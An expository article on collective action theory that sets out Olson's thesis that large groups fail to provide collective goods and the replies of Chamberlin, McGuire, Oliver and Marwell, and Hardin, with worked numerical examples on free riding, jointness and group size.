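# Group size and collective action: Olson's thesis and the critical-mass critique

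## Collective goods, free riding and what counts as a group

Collective action theory is the study of how people who share an interest come to act on it together, or fail to. Its modern form dates from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson, an economist, argued that self-interested people will often go without something they all want because each would rather let the others provide it. He added that this problem is worse in large groups than in small ones. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have debated this second claim, the group-size thesis, since the 1970s.

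CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation*, part of an economics textbook, has a case small enough to work through by hand. Four farmers would all benefit from work on a shared irrigation system. Each can put in $10 or nothing. Every $10 put in raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8, so a single contribution yields $32 in crops. The payoff to one of the farmers, Kim, depends on how many of the other three pay:

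| Other farmers who pay | Kim's payoff if she pays | Kim's payoff if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 | $0 |
| 1 | $6 | $8 |
| 2 | $14 | $16 |
| 3 | $22 | $24 |

Kim is $2 better off keeping her money, whatever the others do. If she pays $10, her own farm gains $8 and her neighbours gain $24 between them, but she benefits from anything they pay even if she pays nothing. The other three face the same choice. If all four care only about their own money, nobody pays and nobody gains anything, although each would have been $22 better off had they all paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, here with four players instead of the usual two.

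To free ride is to enjoy a collective good without contributing to its cost. Kim free rides if her three neighbours pay for the irrigation work and she collects her $24 without paying. If the temptation to free ride stops everyone from paying, nobody is free riding, because there is no irrigation work to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where the good is never provided from cases where it is provided but some of the people who enjoy it have left the work to others.

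People can also contribute by holding back, as when they limit their own pollution. Russell Hardin's *The Back of the Invisible Hand* (1982), the opening chapter of a book on collective action, gives the example of city smog that would clear if all drivers paid for an antipollution device. Nearly everyone might vote for a law requiring the device, yet too few would buy one voluntarily. These choices are consistent because the law makes every other driver pay as well, whereas a lone buyer pays the full price and breathes much the same air as before.

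All this assumes that people pursue only their own material gain. Hardin calls this assumption narrow rationality and uses it as a benchmark. He does not suppose that it covers all human behaviour, and it plainly does not. According to CORE Econ, 20% or more of players cooperate in two-person prisoner's dilemmas played once, and about half do when they play the same opponent repeatedly.

The result also depends on how much each contribution returns to the contributor. Kim holds back because $10 of her money returns $8 to her. If it returned $12, she would pay even if no one else did. A contribution's value to the person making it can change with the number of other contributors. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person might dodge the cost of a police force that millions of others support, but join a local vigilante group if there were no police.

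### Exclusion and jointness

Olson defines a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once any member consumes it. Economists more often call this a "public good". A good still qualifies if excluding people is physically possible but would cost too much to be worth doing. Whether a good is collective also depends on the group. A parade is a collective good to people who live in tall buildings along the route, but a private good to those who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands. A tariff is a collective good to the industry that sought it and a burden on the customers who pay the higher price.

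The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, say that a good has jointness of supply when it costs the same no matter how many people enjoy it. The opposite of jointness is rivalry, the degree to which one member's use of a good leaves less for the others. Cook and Karp, in *Providing for the Common Good*, note that researchers who study shared grazing land and similar resources call rivalry "subtractability".

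The definition based on cost and the one based on use describe the same property. Oliver and Marwell imagine a university department whose rules put every computer terminal in a public room. If half the members want to work at any one time, a department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. If the department grows from ten to a hundred, it can buy forty-five more terminals, and the cost rises with the number of users. Or it can keep the original five and let people queue, and each user leaves less for the rest.

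Since exclusion and jointness are separate properties, a good can have either one without the other:

| | Cost stays the same as users are added | Cost rises in step with users |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers can shut people out** | A bridge with a toll gate | Private food |
| **Suppliers cannot feasibly shut people out** | Defence of a border | Computer terminals that a whole department may use |

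Only the bottom row holds collective goods. A bridge belongs there if nobody can feasibly put up a gate, and the terminals would move to the top row if the university dropped its rule and let people lock them in their offices. Whether a good is excludable therefore depends partly on laws and equipment, which people can change. Fish in the open sea are a less contrived example of the bottom right-hand cell, because no one can keep other boats away and every fish caught leaves one fewer for everybody else.

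The columns are the ends of a scale. Many goods have partial jointness, meaning that their cost rises with the number of users, but more slowly than the number itself. The farmers' irrigation system could fall almost anywhere on the scale. If a fifth farm joins the channel and there is water to spare, a $10 contribution might still add $8 to the crop on every farm, including the new one. If the water is already fully used, the same $32 of extra crops might have to be split among five farms, or $6.40 each. The system is equally hard to withhold from a neighbour in both cases, but contributors gain less from their own contributions when the water is fully used.

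Writers have not always treated jointness and the infeasibility of exclusion as separate properties. Oliver (1993) points out in *Formal Models of Collective Action* that early work, including Paul Samuelson's of 1954, required both of a "pure" public good, while later authors tend to treat jointness as varying from good to good. Olson required only that exclusion be infeasible. He added in a footnote that at least one of the collective goods in his book had no jointness, and that most had a good deal of it.

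How rival a good is depends on whose costs are counted. Oliver and Marwell insist that the relevant cost for collective action is the one that falls on the people who act. A tax loophole that a thousand companies can use costs the treasury far more than a loophole for one company, but the lobbyists who obtain it may have to spend the same amount either way. A company weighs the cost of lobbying when it decides whether to contribute. Similarly, the cost of cleaning up pollution grows with the number of polluters, but the cost of campaigning for a law that makes them clean it up does not. An analyst who counted the whole cost to society would class both goods as rival and misjudge the choice facing potential campaigners.

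"The same amount" is an approximation. Olson observed that once a lobby's demands start to look excessive, resistance grows and each further concession costs disproportionately more to win. If a loophole for a thousand firms alarms the finance ministry and a loophole for one does not, the lobbyists' costs will rise with the number of firms.

### Who belongs to the group

The literature on collective action uses "group" more broadly than ordinary speech does, because the members need not know one another or belong to an organization. Oliver and Marwell define a group as everyone in the relevant population who has a positive interest in the good. They describe this usage as fairly standard in economics but different from the most common one in sociology, and they compare it to the idea of an "interest group". Newspapers use that term for lobbying organizations, but here it means all the people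 who would benefit from a given collective good, whether or not anyone has organized them.

Some very large interest groups have hardly any organization. Olson's article *collective action*, in the 2008 edition of *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, gives consumers and the unemployed as examples. Consumers share an interest in opposing laws that prop up producers' prices, yet there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organization that works mainly for them. The unemployed also have a common interest, but Olson did not find them organized for collective action anywhere.

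The size of a group can differ greatly from the size of any organization that acts for it and from the number of people who pay. Suppose a thousand firms would gain from a tax loophole, two hundred of them belong to a trade association, and ten of those put up nearly all the money for lobbying. The group has a thousand members, including the 990 firms that give little or nothing, since a firm can free ride on a good only if it benefits from it. A claim that "small groups succeed" refers to the thousand firms that would gain, so evidence about the ten that fund the lobbying does not bear on it directly.

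Membership also depends on the good in question, and one person belongs to many groups at once. Olson notes that workers in a union share an interest in a higher wage rate, but each also has a private interest in personal income, which varies with the hours that person works. Firms in a competitive industry share an interest in a high price for their product, but their interests conflict over output, because each wants to sell as much as possible at that price and the price falls when all of them do so.

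### The theory that Olson rejected

Before 1965 most social scientists expected people with a common interest to act on it, much as a single person acts on a private one, so they saw little to explain. Olson found this assumption in early American theories of labour unions, the Marxian theory of class conflict and John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of "countervailing power", but his main target was the "group theory" of American political science.

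Arthur Bentley had founded that school in 1908 with *The Process of Government*, which treats public policy as the outcome of groups pushing against one another. Bentley expected the larger interest usually to prevail. In one of his examples, which Olson retells, a few owners of heavy wagons are ruining a town's roads. Bentley was confident that the mass of taxpayers was "bound to win" in the end and force the wagon owners to fit wider tires, even though many taxpayers might not know about the dispute.

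Bentley said little about how such a mass of people would come to exert pressure. David Truman, a later member of the school, tried to explain this. As societies grow more complicated, Truman argued, economic change disturbs people's lives, and the people it hurts form associations to defend themselves. Where no association exists, the possibility that one might form restrains politicians and rival interests. Olson replied that by this reasoning the major British unions should have begun amid the dislocation of the Industrial Revolution, but they date from the calmer years after 1850. He conceded that the law had banned unions for part of the earlier period, which weakens the example. His objection to unorganized "potential" groups is harder to answer. If such a group never organizes, a follower of Truman can always say that nobody had damaged its interests badly enough, so no observation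 could count against the theory.

Oliver describes how scholars of the time explained why people did not act. Some took inaction as proof that no common interest existed. Others blamed apathy or a lack of organization, solidarity, education or resources.

Olson argued that older writers made a logical error when they concluded that groups would look after their common interests because individuals look after their own. The members share an interest in having the good, but they have "no common interest in paying the cost" of it, and each would prefer that the others pay. As evidence, Olson pointed out that the national state has to levy taxes even though it can draw on patriotism, a common culture and everyone's need for law and order. He wrote that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions. Oliver credits the book with reversing the burden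 of explanation, so that most social scientists now expect inaction and look for reasons when people do act together.

### The dispute over size

The suspicion that group size affects cooperation is much older than Olson. David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but that a thousand people could hardly do so, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

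Hardin summed up Olson's thesis in 1982 as "large groups will fail; small groups may succeed". Critics answer that a larger group may do worse or better, depending on the collective good and on how the group's members differ from one another.

John Chamberlin and Martin McGuire published two of the early replies in 1974, and Hardin reviewed the question at length in 1982. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (1985), Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira began to develop a theory of the few highly interested and resourceful members who either supply a good themselves or get others to start contributing. Oliver and Marwell applied that theory to the group-size thesis in 1988. In *The paradox of group size*, a chapter of their 1993 book, they called the debate "almost classic".

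## Olson's case that small and privileged groups provide more

Kim, the farmer in the irrigation example, could never gain by paying, because each $10 she put in returned only $8 to her. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson argues that whether a member would gain by paying, even if they had to cover the whole cost, depends on how much of the group's benefit goes to them. He derives the group-size thesis from the tendency of shares to be bigger in small groups.

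### When one member will pay alone

Olson illustrates his model with property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. If one owner wins the rebate, all the others get it too, in proportion to the value of their property. The model has five quantities:

- T is the amount of the good the group obtains, here the rebate per dollar of property.
- Vg is what that amount is worth to the whole group. For the owners, it is T multiplied by the total value of their property.
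- Vi is what it is worth to one member, i.
- Fi is that member's share of the group's benefit, or Vi divided by Vg.
- C is the total cost of obtaining the good.

A member gains by paying the whole cost if Vi is greater than C. Dividing both sides by Vg turns this into Olson's condition:

Fi > C/Vg

A member gains by buying the good alone if their share of the group's total benefit is larger than the good's cost as a fraction of that total. If the good costs a fifth of what it is worth to the group, anyone who receives more than a fifth of the benefit would rather buy it alone than go without.

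Suppose a good is worth 100 to the group as a whole (Vg) and costs 20 to provide (C). In a group of four equal members, each member's share is worth 25. Any member who pays the full 20 still gains 5, so someone probably will, and the other three get their 25 for nothing. In a group of ten equal members, each share is worth only 10. Anyone who paid alone would lose 10, so nobody does, and the group forgoes a gain of 80. Both calculations hold Vg at 100, so adding six members only makes each share smaller. Critics later objected that Vg often grows as members join.

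Even in this simple version, the division of the benefit matters as well as the number of members. If one of the ten members has a share worth 30 and the other nine divide the remaining 70, the large member pays for the good and gains 10. Olson concluded that a group with unequal members is more likely to obtain a collective good than an otherwise identical group of equals.

### Why the members who pay stop short

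So far the good has come in a single unit, and the only question was whether anyone would buy it. Usually a group can have more or less of a good, and then it also matters how much the paying member buys. That member will stop when the next unit costs more than it is worth to him or her. Olson writes the stopping point as

Fi × (dVg/dT) = dC/dT

where dVg/dT is the value of a little more of the good to the whole group and dC/dT is what that little more costs. The group would do best to continue until dVg/dT itself equals dC/dT. Because Fi is less than one, the member who pays stops sooner.

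To see how much sooner, let every unit be worth 100 to the group, and let the first unit cost 20, the second 40, the third 60 and so on. The group's best choice is to buy four units, which are worth 400 and cost 200. (A fifth would cost exactly what it was worth.) The amount it actually gets depends on its largest member:

| Largest member's share | Worth of each unit to that member | Units bought | Group's benefit minus cost |
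|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 25 | 1 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 140 |

The members' separate purchases do not add up to the right amount, even though their shares add up to one, because whatever one member buys goes to all of them. In the group of four equals, once somebody has bought the first unit, everyone has it. The second costs 40 and is worth 25 to each of them, so nobody buys it. Olson therefore expected even successful small groups to obtain too little. He also expected the shortfall to grow with group size, since the largest share is usually smaller in larger groups.

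A group can avoid the shortfall by dividing the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as its benefits. If the four equal members each pay a quarter, the fourth unit costs each member 20 and brings each 25, so all four want it. Under any other division, somebody pays a larger share of the extra cost than they receive of the extra benefit, and that person stops contributing too early. Olson found an example in farm tenancy. A tenant who pays for all the fertilizer but keeps only half the crop will not spend $10 on fertilizer that adds $15 to the harvest, because the tenant gets only $7.50 of it. The landlord has the same reason to skimp on drains and buildings.

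### The exploitation of the great by the small

Unequal groups obtain more of the good but divide its cost disproportionately. In a group of three members with shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the same costs as before, the largest member buys two units for 60, receives benefits worth 100 and gains 40. Each smaller member pays nothing and gains 50, more than the largest member, who values the good twice as much. Neither smaller member has a reason to buy a third unit, which would cost 60 and bring each of them 25.

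Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He put the word in quotation marks and regretted its moral overtones, because he meant only that some members' sacrifices were out of proportion to their benefits.

The large member might bargain by threatening to buy less unless the others contribute. Olson thought such threats would seldom be believable. If the large member cuts back by one unit, it loses benefits worth 50, while each small member loses only 25. The large member also has less to gain, because a small member will never agree to pay much.

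The example exaggerates the imbalance because it leaves out income effects. A member who has spent heavily on the good is poorer and less willing to buy more, while those who got it free are richer and may want to add some. In his *New Palgrave* article, Olson says that these effects reduce the imbalance but don't remove it. He suggests looking for it in military alliances such as NATO and in metropolitan areas. For instance, a central city that builds roads for commuters may bear much of the cost for its suburbs.

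### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups into three kinds according to what their members have reason to do.

A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from the good to pay for some of it alone. The group of four equals is privileged, and so is the group of ten in which one member has a share worth 30. Such a group may need no organization. Olson spoke only of a "presumption" that it will get the good, because all four equals might hold back, each expecting another to pay. He doubted that they would keep making that mistake forever.

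In an intermediate group, nobody would pay alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether any one of them is contributing. The ten equals could be such a group. Three of them could split the cost of 20 and each gain a little over 3, though each would rather that three others did it. If one of the three then stopped paying, the cost to each of the other two would rise from under 7 to 10, which is all the good is worth to them, so they might stop too. A member who foresees this may keep paying, or may gamble that the others will carry on. Olson considered the outcome indeterminate and compared the situation to an industry with a handful of firms, where each has to guess how the rest will respond.

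A latent group is so large that no member's contribution noticeably affects the others. If one member stops contributing, nobody else's burden changes enough to provoke a reaction, so the member has nothing to fear from stopping. Olson was certain that such a group would not supply itself with a collective good unless compulsion or a selective incentive moved its members to contribute. A selective incentive is his term for a private reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes.

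The boundary between intermediate and latent groups therefore depends on whether members notice one another's contributions. That depends mostly on the group's size, but also on information, since a group can publish the names of those who have paid. Olson conceded this in a footnote, but he knew of no group that had done much more than keep its members better informed.

Olson also answered critics who thought latent groups could do more than he claimed. Some argued that a sensible member would keep paying dues for fear that stopping would lead others to stop and the organization would collapse. Olson replied that by the same logic no wheat farmer would grow more wheat, for fear that all the others would do the same and ruin the price. Farmers do grow more, because no one else changes plans on account of one farm. Another critic proposed that an organization could poll its members and go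 ahead only if nearly all pledged to contribute. Olson answered that each member could safely refuse if the plan could survive a few refusals, and could demand a bribe for signing if it needed every pledge.

Olson claimed that latent groups would fail even if their members were unselfish. A farmer who cared only about other farmers would still not cut production to raise the price, since no one would notice the difference. Olson compared such a sacrifice to fighting a flood with a pail. This argument is weaker than the rest. A $10 contribution that gives a million people a tenth of a cent each produces $1,000 of benefit, and a generous person who added up the benefits might think the money well spent. Olson's conclusion holds for altruists who care only about effects that somebody can perceive.

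### Three reasons why size hurts

Olson gathered the argument into three reasons, which he called separate but cumulative.

Olson's first reason is that each member of a larger group receives a smaller fraction of whatever he or she achieves for the group. The reward for acting is therefore smaller, and the group falls further short of the best amount of the good. In his later article, Olson gave the example of a group of identical members, where one who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit if the group has ten members and a millionth if it has a million.

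As a group grows, it also becomes harder to find a few members who could cover the cost between them. When the good is worth 100 and costs 20, a set of members can gain by buying it only if they receive more than a fifth of the benefit. If all members benefit equally, that takes three people in a group of ten, 21 in a group of a hundred, and 201 in a group of a thousand. Three people can watch one another and agree on a bargain, but 201 would probably need an organization.

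The third reason is the cost of organizing. Members have to find one another, agree on who pays what, and perhaps hire staff and rent an office. A group has to meet some minimum of these costs before it obtains any of the good, and Olson argued that this minimum rises with the number of members. He allowed that the cost per member might not rise, because organizing has economies of scale. Some groups also have the advantage of being already organized for another purpose.

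The first two reasons depend on each member's benefit shrinking as the group grows, and so on the fixed Vg of the worked example. The third does not, because a thousand people are harder to organize than ten even if each stands to gain as much as before. But a privileged group of any size can avoid organizing costs, since it can provide the good without organizing.

Olson's view of how well small groups provide collective goods changed over the years. In his 1965 book, he argued that they provide less than the best amount. In a 1971 appendix, he considered whether they could reach that amount by bargaining and thought they would often fail, because members hold out for better terms, bargaining takes valuable time, and circumstances may change before they agree. He was more hopeful in his *New Palgrave* article, where he said that a sufficiently small group with enough time will normally obtain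 the goods it wants. In all three versions, latent groups don't bargain, because no member has anything to gain from bargaining with any other.

### The evidence in the book

Olson thought everyday experience supported him. People at a large meeting all want sound decisions and an early finish, but each knows that one person's preparation will hardly affect the result. Few therefore prepare, and organizations hand the real work to committees. He cited research by John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. US Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4 members at the time. In experiments by A. Paul Hare, groups of five boys generally did better than groups of twelve.

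These findings show that small decision-making bodies work well, but not that small interest groups do. A bank's committee makes decisions for the whole bank, and the bank chose the committee's size. Thousands of people may benefit from a good decision.

Company shareholders fit the theory more closely. Together they own the firm and can dismiss its managers. In a company with thousands of small shareholders, anyone who campaigned against bad managers would pay for the campaign while nearly all the gains went to the others, so managers are fairly safe. Olson observed that when a few people own the shares, they do control the company. Some people do try to overthrow the management, but he noted that most of them want to run the company themselves. This exception fits his argument because they would not have to share the benefits of control with the other shareholders.

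Olson also looked at the history of labour unions, which first appeared in building, printing, shoemaking and other trades with small workplaces. The vast steel and automobile plants were among the last to organize. Olson claimed only that group size was part of the reason. The usual explanation was that skilled workers are easier to organize, but he pointed out that unions also came early to coal mining, which had small firms and relied on unskilled workers.

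Olson's most important case was business lobbying. Political scientists had long wondered why business, a small minority, had so much influence in a democracy. Olson answered that business is divided into industries, many with few enough firms to be privileged or intermediate groups. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Workers, consumers and farmers number in the thousands or millions and belong to latent groups. A small industry can therefore win a tariff at the expense of millions of customers who never organize against it. As Pecorino (2025) describes it in *Group size paradox*, the conclusion is that concentrated interests are likely to defeat diffuse ones because they are better at supplying themselves with political action.

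Olson compared business as a whole, which is a latent group, with the many smaller groups within it. Particular industries won tax loopholes and favourable regulations, but the business community failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare laws. The National Association of Manufacturers, which lobbied for business as a whole, had a few thousand members, and about 5% of them supplied half its money.

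The comparison is suggestive, but Olson's examples do not show whether an industry lobby might succeed because it has few members or because it has few opponents. As Olson himself noted, a tariff on one product costs each customer very little and may meet no organized opposition, whereas a campaign against the welfare state has to defeat the labour unions. The membership figures also count members of associations, which may be much smaller than the industries they serve.

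### Inclusive and exclusive goods

Firms in an industry often want to work together to keep prices up by limiting output, and to lobby the government. Olson noticed that they feel very differently about newcomers depending on which of these they are doing.

A high price is an exclusive good, meaning that those who benefit from it want fewer others to share it. Buyers will take only so much at that price, so each firm's sales reduce what the others can sell. Each firm would be happiest if all the others left the industry. A tariff or a tax cut is an inclusive good, which its beneficiaries welcome others to share, because a new firm takes little or nothing from the rest and may help pay the lobbyists.

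Whether a group is exclusive or inclusive depends on the good it seeks, so the same firms can form an exclusive group in the market and an inclusive one in politics. Olson used this distinction to explain the mixed feelings of labour unions, which preach working-class solidarity but also write apprenticeship rules that keep workers out of a trade. According to *Type of Goods and Collective Action*, later scholars now call exclusive goods "common-pool resources", such as fish in the open sea, and inclusive goods "public goods".

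Olson's model also works for the exclusive case. A firm that holds back output loses sales, while the whole industry benefits from the higher price. If production costs nothing, the firm gains from holding back only if its share of the industry's output is larger than the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales the industry loses when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a quarter, a firm with a quarter of the market that cuts its output by 4% reduces the industry's output by 1% and raises the price by 4%, so it roughly breaks even. A bigger firm would gain and a smaller one would lose. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, nobody would hold back unless a 1% rise in price reduced the industry's sales by less than 0.001%. The nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot had reached the same result for markets, and Olson regarded it as a special case of his own.

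Firms too small to gain by limiting output alone may agree to limit it together, but then nearly all of them have to take part. Suppose ten firms each sell 100 tonnes, and buyers will take only 800 tonnes in total at the higher price the firms want. The price holds if every firm cuts back to 80 tonnes. If one firm instead raises its sales to 260 tonnes to profit from the high price, the other nine have to cut back to 60 tonnes each to maintain it. If that firm could expand to 800 tonnes, it would take the entire market, and only it would benefit from the others' cuts.

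Because the agreement may be worthless unless all ten firms join, each can hold out, refusing to join until the others offer it a large part of the gains. Since every firm can do this, they may never agree. Olson pointed out that firms in an exclusive group want as few rivals as possible, yet need the cooperation of every rival they have. He added that a holdout is less dangerous where costs rise steeply with output, because the firm that refuses cannot expand very far.

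A lobby for a tariff can succeed without every firm. If one firm in ten will not contribute, the other nine pay somewhat more and still get the whole tariff. Threatening to stay out therefore gives a firm little leverage, and Olson expected much less bargaining in inclusive groups like this one than in exclusive groups. When the good is exclusive, having few members both helps and hurts, because each firm has a large stake in the price but can also wreck the agreement.

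### The footnotes on jointness and tautology

Olson says in a footnote that exclusive goods have no jointness of supply and that inclusive goods have a considerable degree of it. The kind of good without jointness that he mentioned earlier, in his footnote on page 14, is therefore the higher price that firms get by limiting output. Most of the book is about lobbies and unions seeking inclusive goods.

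Oliver and Marwell complain that after the footnote on page 14, Olson never discusses how jointness would affect his argument about size. He comes closest in a long footnote on pages 48 and 49, where he imagines a small group with a good so cheap that any member would pay for it alone. Millions of people then join without raising the cost. He admits that the original member would still pay, and that a very large group would therefore have a collective good without compulsion or private rewards.

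Olson called this case logically conceivable but "surely empirically trivial", and he argued that the group would still do very badly. In the earlier figures, a member who values each unit at 25 buys one unit for 20 and stops, because the second costs 40. If a million people each value a unit at 25, it is worth 25 million to the group, which should then buy about 1.25 million units but gets only one. This reply is strong for goods that people want in ever larger amounts, but weaker when one unit is all anybody needs, as with a bill that either passes or fails.

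In the same footnote, Olson answered the charge that his theory is true by definition. He saw that he could remove every exception by calling any group that provides itself with a collective good "small" and any group that does not "large", but he refused because no evidence could then count against the theory. Instead, he offered the empirical hypothesis that the collective goods large groups want cost more than the small fraction of the benefit that any one member would receive. In the 1971 appendix he granted that he might be wrong, but exceptions seemed so rare to him that they were hardly worth mentioning.

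Oliver and Marwell thought critics had established that Olson's argument is "either tautological or wrong". They note that Olson often seems to define a large group as one in which no contribution is noticeable. If so, it is true by definition that members of large groups see little point in contributing. The hypothesis in the footnote is not tautological, because it could be false. But it concerns how the cost of a good compares with the stake of the member who wants it most, and the number of members does not determine that.

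## The reply that the effect of size depends on rivalry

In the earlier example, a good costs 20 and is worth 100 to the group, whether four people share it or ten. One of four equal members would get 25 and so gain by paying for it alone, while one of ten would get 10 and lose. Keeping the total at 100 assumes that the good is fully rival, because any benefit to the six new members reduces the original four's benefit by the same amount.

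Many collective goods do not behave that way. Suppose the good is a change in the law that saves every member 25, however many members there are. Ten members gain 250 between them. Each member's share of the benefit has fallen from a quarter to a tenth, as Olson expected, but the cost has also fallen as a fraction of the benefit, from 20% to 8%. A tenth is more than 8%, so Olson's condition, Fi > C/Vg, still holds, and any of the ten would still gain by paying the 20. In a group of a thousand, each share is 0.1% and the cost is 0.08% of the benefit. The number of members cancels out of the condition, which holds at any group size because each member's saving of 25 exceeds the cost of 20.

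If the law saves each member only 15, no member will pay for it alone, whether the group has four members or a thousand. The law costs more than any one member would save, however many others would benefit.

### How much a group of equals provides

The law in this example either passes or fails, but the replies of 1974 dealt with goods that a group can have in larger or smaller amounts. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, distinguished two claims in Olson's book, that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a good and that they provide less of it in absolute terms. Chamberlin disputed only the second, working within Olson's framework. McGuire (1974), in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision*, reached the same result for goods with complete jointness of supply.

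A simple version of the model shows why. A group has n identical members, each with an income of w. Each gives an amount g towards the good and keeps w − g for private use. The good is jointly supplied, so every member enjoys all of G, the sum of everyone's gifts. A member's satisfaction depends on both private spending and the good:

satisfaction = (w − g)^(1−a) × G^a

Here a is the weight, between 0 and 1, that members put on the collective good. People with tastes of this form want to devote the fraction a of everything they have to the good.

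Let H be the total that the other members give. To any one member, H is like extra income that has already gone into the good. The member has w + H altogether and wants the fraction a of it to take the form of the good:

G = a(w + H)

Since the others have already supplied H, the member gives only the difference:

g = aw − (1 − a)H

If a is 0.5 and w is 10, this becomes g = 5 − H/2. Someone alone gives $5, and someone in a group gives 50 cents less for every dollar the others give.

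Identical members all end up giving the same amount, so the others' gifts make up (n − 1)/n of the total. Substituting that for H in the equation for G and solving gives the total that the group provides:

G = naw / (a + n(1 − a))

The best total is easier to find. If all the members agreed to give the same g, each would enjoy n × g of the good. The n multiplies everyone's satisfaction by the same factor whatever g they choose, so they should each give what a person alone would give, which is aw. The best total is therefore naw. With a at 0.5 and w at 10, the results are:

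| Members | Each member gives | Total provided | Best total | Total as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.09 | 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.90 | 500 | 2% |

The total rises with every new member but never exceeds 10, the point at which a member would stop giving altogether. Each member's gift shrinks, and the total falls further short of the best total the group could have had. The claim that large groups "provide less" is therefore true of the gift per head and of the total relative to the best one, but false of the total itself.

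The members are also better off in the larger group. Each of the ten keeps 9.09 for private use and enjoys 9.09 of the good, while each member of a pair has 6.67 of each. The newcomers and the original members free ride on each other to some extent.

### What the result assumes

In the model, each member takes the others' gifts as given, which economists call Cournot behaviour, after Cournot's theory of markets. Chamberlin described this as a process of adjustment in which people respond to what others have done without expecting anyone to respond to them. In a pair, one member might start by giving 5. The other then gives 2.5, so the first cuts back to 3.75. The second goes up to 3.125, and the two gifts converge on 3.33. Until they do, each member wrongly assumes that the other's gift will not change.

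A larger group may not settle so easily. If ten people each start by giving 5 and all adjust at once, each sees the others giving 45 and cuts their own gift to nothing. Each then sees the others giving nothing and goes back to 5. Members avoid this if they take turns adjusting. In *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision*, Okuguchi (1984) worked out general conditions under which the adjustments in McGuire's model settle. Okuguchi also let members' tastes differ and found that, under a reasonable assumption about those tastes, the total still rises as the group grows.

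People who can foresee one another's reactions may behave differently. Suppose one member of the pair can commit to a gift before the other chooses. That member does best by giving nothing, because the partner will then give 5. The total drops from 6.67 to 5, the amount one person would provide alone. This is a reason for caution about very small groups, where members know each other well enough to try this. In a group of a thousand, it is more realistic to assume that each person takes the others' gifts as given.

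In the model, the collective good is also a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they become richer. Others' gifts leave a member better off, and the member spends part of that gain on private goods and part on the collective good. Chamberlin called this the income effect. As a result, a dollar given by someone else reduces a member's own gift by only 50 cents in the example, and the total rises.

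Olson left income effects out of the main argument of his book. He acknowledged in a footnote that this made the case "much too simple" and credited the economist Richard Zeckhauser with pointing out their importance. Without income effects, each dollar from others replaces a full dollar of a member's own money, so the total amount of a jointly supplied good is the same in a group of any size. If successive units cost 20, 40 and 60, and each is worth 25 to every member, the group gets one unit whether it has four members or a million. The total would fall in larger groups if people wanted less of the good as they became richer, which may happen when it is a cheap substitute for something they would rather buy privately.

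Chamberlin set aside the opposite extreme, in which people do not reduce their contributions at all when others give. Such a group would supply the good in proportion to its size, or even devote all its resources to it, which Chamberlin thought highly unlikely.

The model also assumes, less conspicuously, that every newcomer brings an income of 10, so a group of ten has 100 to spend and a person alone has 10. If ten people instead divide a single income of 10 equally, they provide a total of 0.91, compared with 5 from one person who has all the money. The best total is 5 in both cases. The model therefore favours large groups when growth brings in more resources, but supports Olson when the same resources are spread over more people. An example of the second case is a comparison between a few big firms and many small ones with the same combined revenue.

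### When members use the good up

If the good is fully rival and the members divide it equally, each enjoys only G/n. With the tastes in this example, nobody's gift changes, so the totals in the table stay the same. In a group of ten, a dollar now brings its giver only a tenth as much of the good as before. But the giver also has only a tenth as much of it and so values each extra bit ten times as highly, which cancels the first change.

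The amount each member gets to use does fall as the group grows, from 5 for a person alone to 3.33 in a pair, 0.91 in a group of ten and 0.10 in a group of a hundred. In the group of ten, each member keeps 9.09 and receives 0.91 of the good, when every member could have kept 5 and received 5. Every newcomer now makes the existing members worse off, which is how Olson said firms view new rivals in their market.

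The total still rises slowly in this case only because of the particular tastes. It can also fall, as with the good worth 100 in all, which a group of four equal members buys but a group of ten does not.

Chamberlin called the loss to existing members the congestion effect and contrasted it with the income effect. He concluded that as a group grows, the benefits it provides increase if the good is inclusive and decrease if it is exclusive. If the good has some rivalry, the benefits can increase or decrease, depending on which effect is stronger.

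This argument used Olson's own distinction to criticize him, since he had applied the group-size thesis to both kinds of good. If Chamberlin is right, the claim about absolute amounts is false for the lobbies and unions Olson cared about most, but true for the price-fixing agreements he discussed mainly for contrast.

### Hardin's two classifications

In his 1982 book on collective action, Hardin traced the problem to Olson's treating two classifications of groups as one, according to Wikisum's *Hardin*. This is the only source used here for his argument, and it consists of anonymous reading notes by political science graduate students, so the finer points may be theirs and not his. Groups can be small, intermediate or large, depending on how many members they have, and they can also be privileged or latent, depending on whether any member has reason to provide the good alone. The two classifications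 may often line up, but they don't logically have to.

Hardin replaced the head count with k, the size of the smallest subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" even if nobody else helps. If one member would gain by paying the full cost, k is 1 and the group is privileged. If k is more than 1, Hardin called the group latent. His use of the word is broader than Olson's because it includes groups whose members would notice one another's contributions. An intermediate group is then one whose k is only slightly above 1.

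The law that costs 20 shows how the classifications come apart:

| | One member would pay alone | No member would pay alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Four members** | Each saves 25, so k = 1 | Each saves 15, so k = 2 |
| **A thousand members** | Each saves 25, so k = 1 | Each saves 15, so k = 2; or each saves 10 cents, so k = 201 |

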